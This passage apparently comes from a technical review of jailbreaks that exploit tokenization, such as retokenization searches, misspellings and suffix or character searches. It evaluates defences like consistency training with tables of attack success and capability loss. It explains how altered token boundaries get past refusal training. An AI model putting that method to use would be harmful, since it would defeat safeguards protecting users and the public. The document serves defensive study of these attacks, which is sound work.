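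Retokenizing only the prompt adds no such term, because the model doesn't have to predict how the prompt was split. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same as with canonical training.

The difference also affects what models write. When the researchers trained OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on both prompts and replies, the model learned to write non-canonical tokens itself.

| Rate of splitting in training | Unsafe after search | Non-canonical tokens in the model's output |
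|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 5.5 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

Heavy splitting protected refusal, but it produced output that is unusual for the model and takes more tokens to write. Training on retokenized prompts with canonical replies kept the share of non-canonical output below 0.1%.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to altered versions of a prompt as it responds to the original. Wolf and colleagues train one copy of the model to behave like a second, fixed copy. The fixed copy receives the canonical prompt, while the copy being trained receives retokenized versions of it. The method needs no labels or written refusals, because the model already refuses the canonical version of a harmful request.

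For each prompt, the program draws eight random tokenizations and has the reference write a reply of up to 128 tokens. It then compares the two copies' predictions at every position j in that reply:

D = Σⱼ Σᵥ r(v) log [r(v) / s(v)]

Here r(v) is the probability that the reference assigns to token v after the canonical prompt, and s(v) is the probability that the student assigns to v after a retokenized prompt. D is zero if the two predictions are identical.

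The loss combines the two largest of the eight values, d₁ and d₂, with the value for the canonical prompt, d₀:

loss = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

If d₀ is 0.1 and the two largest values are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.6. Including d₀ keeps the student's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. Using only the two worst tokenizations saved computing time and made no detectable difference to robustness.

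This version can be called output matching. The researchers also tried matching activations in every layer, either at the end of the prompt only (prompt-end matching) or also along the reply (reply matching).

They trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts, drawing about 28% from 320 harmful AdvBench requests and the rest from harmless Alpaca instructions. After training, they ran a new search against each model on 200 other AdvBench requests. The last column of the table shows how often each model refused XSTest's safe prompts.

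| Training | Unsafe after search | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Model's own replies, canonical prompts | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok on prompts and replies (rate 0.3) | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, output matching | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, prompt-end matching | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals and Alpaca answers protected the model as well as output matching did. But it reduced accuracy more on all three capability tests, and in this run it made the model refuse more than three times as many safe prompts. In two more runs with different random seeds, the model refused only 9.2% and 11.0% of safe prompts, so this side effect varies a lot.

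The repair also restored the signal that the attack had suppressed. After output matching, the original model's refusal probe recognised 92.1% of the attacked harmful prompts, up from 31.7%. The researchers had not retrained the probe, so the signal had returned in its original direction.

### What the training data must contain

Output matching failed when the researchers left out any of several components. The search still succeeded on 31.5% of requests when they left out harmful prompts, and the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions when they left out harmless ones.

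The retokenizations also have to split the text heavily. The search succeeded on 16.5% of requests with StochasTok's milder splits, compared with 2.0% with evenly sampled tokenizations.

Training on more tokenizations of each prompt doesn't make up for having fewer prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, Wolf and colleagues cut the number of harmful training prompts from 320 to 40 and reduced the harmless ones in proportion. They also raised the number of tokenizations per prompt from 8 to 64, so the model saw as many different token sequences as before. With sampled replies, the search's success rate rose from 2.2% to 20.6%, and the loss in accuracy on school maths problems grew from 7.5 to 25.9 points. Both results were better when they used the reduced set of prompts with only 8 tokenizations each, at 6.0% and 15.9 points.

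Using more tokenizations also reduced the weight of the canonical prompt in the loss, which could have contributed to the lost accuracy. However, reply matching used the same weights, and its results depended little on the number of prompts. Reply matching is promising for a developer with few harmful examples, but it is not established because each result comes from a single training run.

### What the repair costs

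Every version of consistency training reduced the model's general abilities. The table shows the change in percentage points on tests of knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Model | Matching | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Output | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Prompt-end | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reply | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
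| Llama-3.2-3B | Output | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompt-end | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reply | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Output | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Prompt-end | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reply | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

The losses on OLMo-2-7B might be acceptable, but a developer would probably reject prompt-end matching for Gemma, which lost most of its ability to solve maths problems. Reply matching did the least damage to the two smaller models. Testing only knowledge would have missed much of the harm, because instruction following usually declined more.

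The effect of output matching on over-refusal also depended on the model. The rate barely changed in OLMo-2-7B but rose from 6.0% to 19.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. It fell from 7.0% to 4.0% in Gemma, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether the repair covers other attacks

The training also made the model safer on requests with random typos, although it had included none. On harmful requests with eight characters replaced at random, OLMo-2-7B's unsafe rate fell from 19.5% to zero after output matching and to 1.0% after prompt-end matching. This supports the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues that models read unusual tokens as misspelled text.

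After output matching, the model refused misspelled harmless instructions no more often than before, but its refusal rate on misspelled XSTest prompts rose by 6.4 points. These comparisons are uncertain because the program that detected refusals missed 7.0% to 30.5% of them on misspelled prompts, depending on the model.

Attacks that search for a damaging change to the text gave much worse results. BEAST searches for a suffix to append to the request, and Charmer searches for up to 20 characters to replace. The table shows success rates from a separate set of runs, so the OLMo figures for retokenization differ slightly from those above.

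| Model | Training | Retokenization search | Suffix search (BEAST) | Character search (Charmer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Output matching | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Prompt-end matching | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Output matching | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompt-end matching | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
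| Gemma-3-4B | None | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Output matching | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Prompt-end matching | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |

Output matching nearly eliminated the retokenization weakness in OLMo-2-7B but made suffix attacks more successful, and the same happened in Gemma. A developer who tested only retokenization would have released the model without noticing that it had become more vulnerable to suffix attacks.

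Prompt-end matching is the only version that made suffix attacks less successful on all three models. However, 41% of Gemma's replies to these attacks were degenerate, such as one token repeated over and over. Wolf and colleagues reasonably did not count these replies as successful attacks, since they contain nothing harmful, but part of the apparent protection therefore comes from damage to the model. After this training, Llama-3.2-3B also gave degenerate replies to 24% of harmful requests, even without an attack.

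### Trials in which the repair failed

Li and colleagues had much less success repairing the weakness to misspelled safety-related words. They compared 68 combinations of model and training settings, including 55 trained checkpoints. In the three model families where they controlled for pool size, no version of DPO repaired the weakness consistently across random seeds and pools of examples. Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attack in three of five families, but only because the models also began refusing harmless prompts.

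The two studies differ in training method, data and attack, and any of these could explain their different results. Both teams used Gemma-3-4B, so the choice of model can't fully explain them.

The training method probably matters. Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weights and trains small additions to them, while Wolf and colleagues changed all the weights in their main experiments. But Wolf and colleagues also tried LoRA at the same rank of 16. The retokenization search succeeded on 49.0% of requests after training on identical canonical copies of each prompt, and on 12.0% after training on evenly sampled retokenizations. The refusal rate on safe prompts was about 9% in both cases. LoRA can therefore produce a partial repair without making a model refuse everything.

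The objective may matter more in longer training runs. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several objectives for fine-tuning on harmless data and found that the choice had little effect on safety in small runs but became a main influence on robustness in larger ones. Output matching also gives the student much more information about each prompt than DPO's pairs of replies, because the student learns to match the reference model's full set of probabilities at every position.

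The balance of the training data could explain why the models refused harmless prompts. If most of the fragmented prompts in a training set are harmful, a model can lower its loss by refusing anything fragmented. OLMo-2-7B learned to refuse many ordinary instructions when it was trained only on harmful prompts. A balanced set would pair each fragmented harmful prompt with a harmless one fragmented to the same degree.

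The most important difference between the two studies is probably the attack. Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging misspellings rather than the most damaging token boundaries. The closest test in the other study is Charmer, which also searches for characters to change. Output matching lowered its success rate on OLMo-2-7B only from 50.0% to 41.6%. Consistency training stopped random typos but not typos chosen by a search, and the two studies' results are largely consistent on this, although Charmer's success rate fell much further on Llama-3.2-3B.

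A direct test would be to train one copy of Gemma-3-4B with output matching and another with DPO, using the same balanced set of prompts, and then run both attacks on each copy. If the output-matching copy withstood the misspelling search and the DPO copy did not, the training method would explain the difference. If both failed, the attack would be the better explanation, and the training would need to include deliberately chosen misspellings.

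### Byte-level models

The most fundamental repair is to replace the tokenizer with a model that reads bytes directly, which makes retokenization impossible. This also eliminates rarely used multi-character tokens, and with them most of the causes of glitch tokens.

Processing long byte sequences takes a lot of computation, so newer designs group the bytes inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* uses a small model to predict each next byte and starts a new group where the prediction becomes uncertain. H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, learns where to place the boundaries during its ordinary training.

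The grouping could bring back part of the problem. A typo makes the next bytes harder to predict, so *Byte Latent Transformer* may divide a misspelled word into more groups than a correctly spelled one. The main part of the network would then receive an unusual sequence, much as a token-based model does when a word is fragmented. Unlike a token-based model, *Byte Latent Transformer* can still use the individual bytes, which may be why it handled misspelled questions better.

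A model that reads bytes can still fail for other reasons. Its input still needs markers for the user's turn and the reply, which a developer can misplace. A misspelled word still differs from the spelling in the safety data, and a harmful request can still get past the safety training when it is put in the past tense.

The original experiments with both designs measured prediction and accuracy in models without refusal training. No published study appears to have tested whether a byte-level chat model refuses misspelled harmful requests more reliably than a token-based one. A fair comparison would give both models the same pretraining text and safety data. A byte-level model does prevent retokenization, but without that comparison developers can't assume it refuses more reliably in general.

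### Deciding whether to accept a repair

An attack found on the original model is too easy a test for the repaired one. After output matching, the refusal probe recognised every harmful prompt under the tokenizations that had worked best against the original OLMo-2-7B, but 92.1% under tokenizations found by a new search against the repaired model. The tester therefore has to repeat the search after every repair, using requests that were not in the training data.

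A developer who relies on a single training run can also misjudge how well the repair works. Three runs of prompt-end matching that differed only in their random seeds gave unsafe rates ranging from 1.0% to 8.0%.

The choice of judge can change which repair looks better. Llama-Guard labelled fewer replies as unsafe after StochasTok than after training on the model's own replies to canonical prompts, while the HarmBench classifier gave the opposite ranking. Llama-Guard also labelled 73% of degenerate replies as unsafe. Testers should count such replies separately, because they are neither successful attacks nor successful refusals.

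Later training can undo a repair. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a DPO-trained model that gave no harmful answers on a safety test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 67.0% of the requests, and using 5,000 examples raised the rate only to 67.9%. This experiment used ordinary token boundaries, and nobody seems to have measured how long the protection from consistency training lasts.

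The following checks cover these problems. The developer should set the acceptable limits before training, so that the results can't influence them.

| Check | Condition for accepting the repair |
|---|---|
| New search against the repaired model | The unsafe rate is within the limit on requests absent from training |
| Random retokenization, typos, searched misspellings and suffixes | No attack succeeds more often than before the repair |
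| Harmless requests, both unaltered and altered in the same ways | Refusals have not risen beyond the limit, and answers stay on topic |
| Knowledge, maths and following instructions | The loss on each test is within its own limit |
| At least three training seeds | The worst run meets every limit |
| Two automatic judges and a hand-labelled sample | All agree that the unsafe rate fell, with degenerate replies counted separately |
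| Any later fine-tuning or change of template or tokenizer | The model passes all the checks again |

The number of test requests limits how much a pass can prove. If a model gives no unsafe replies to 200 randomly chosen requests, its true unsafe rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no unsafe replies.
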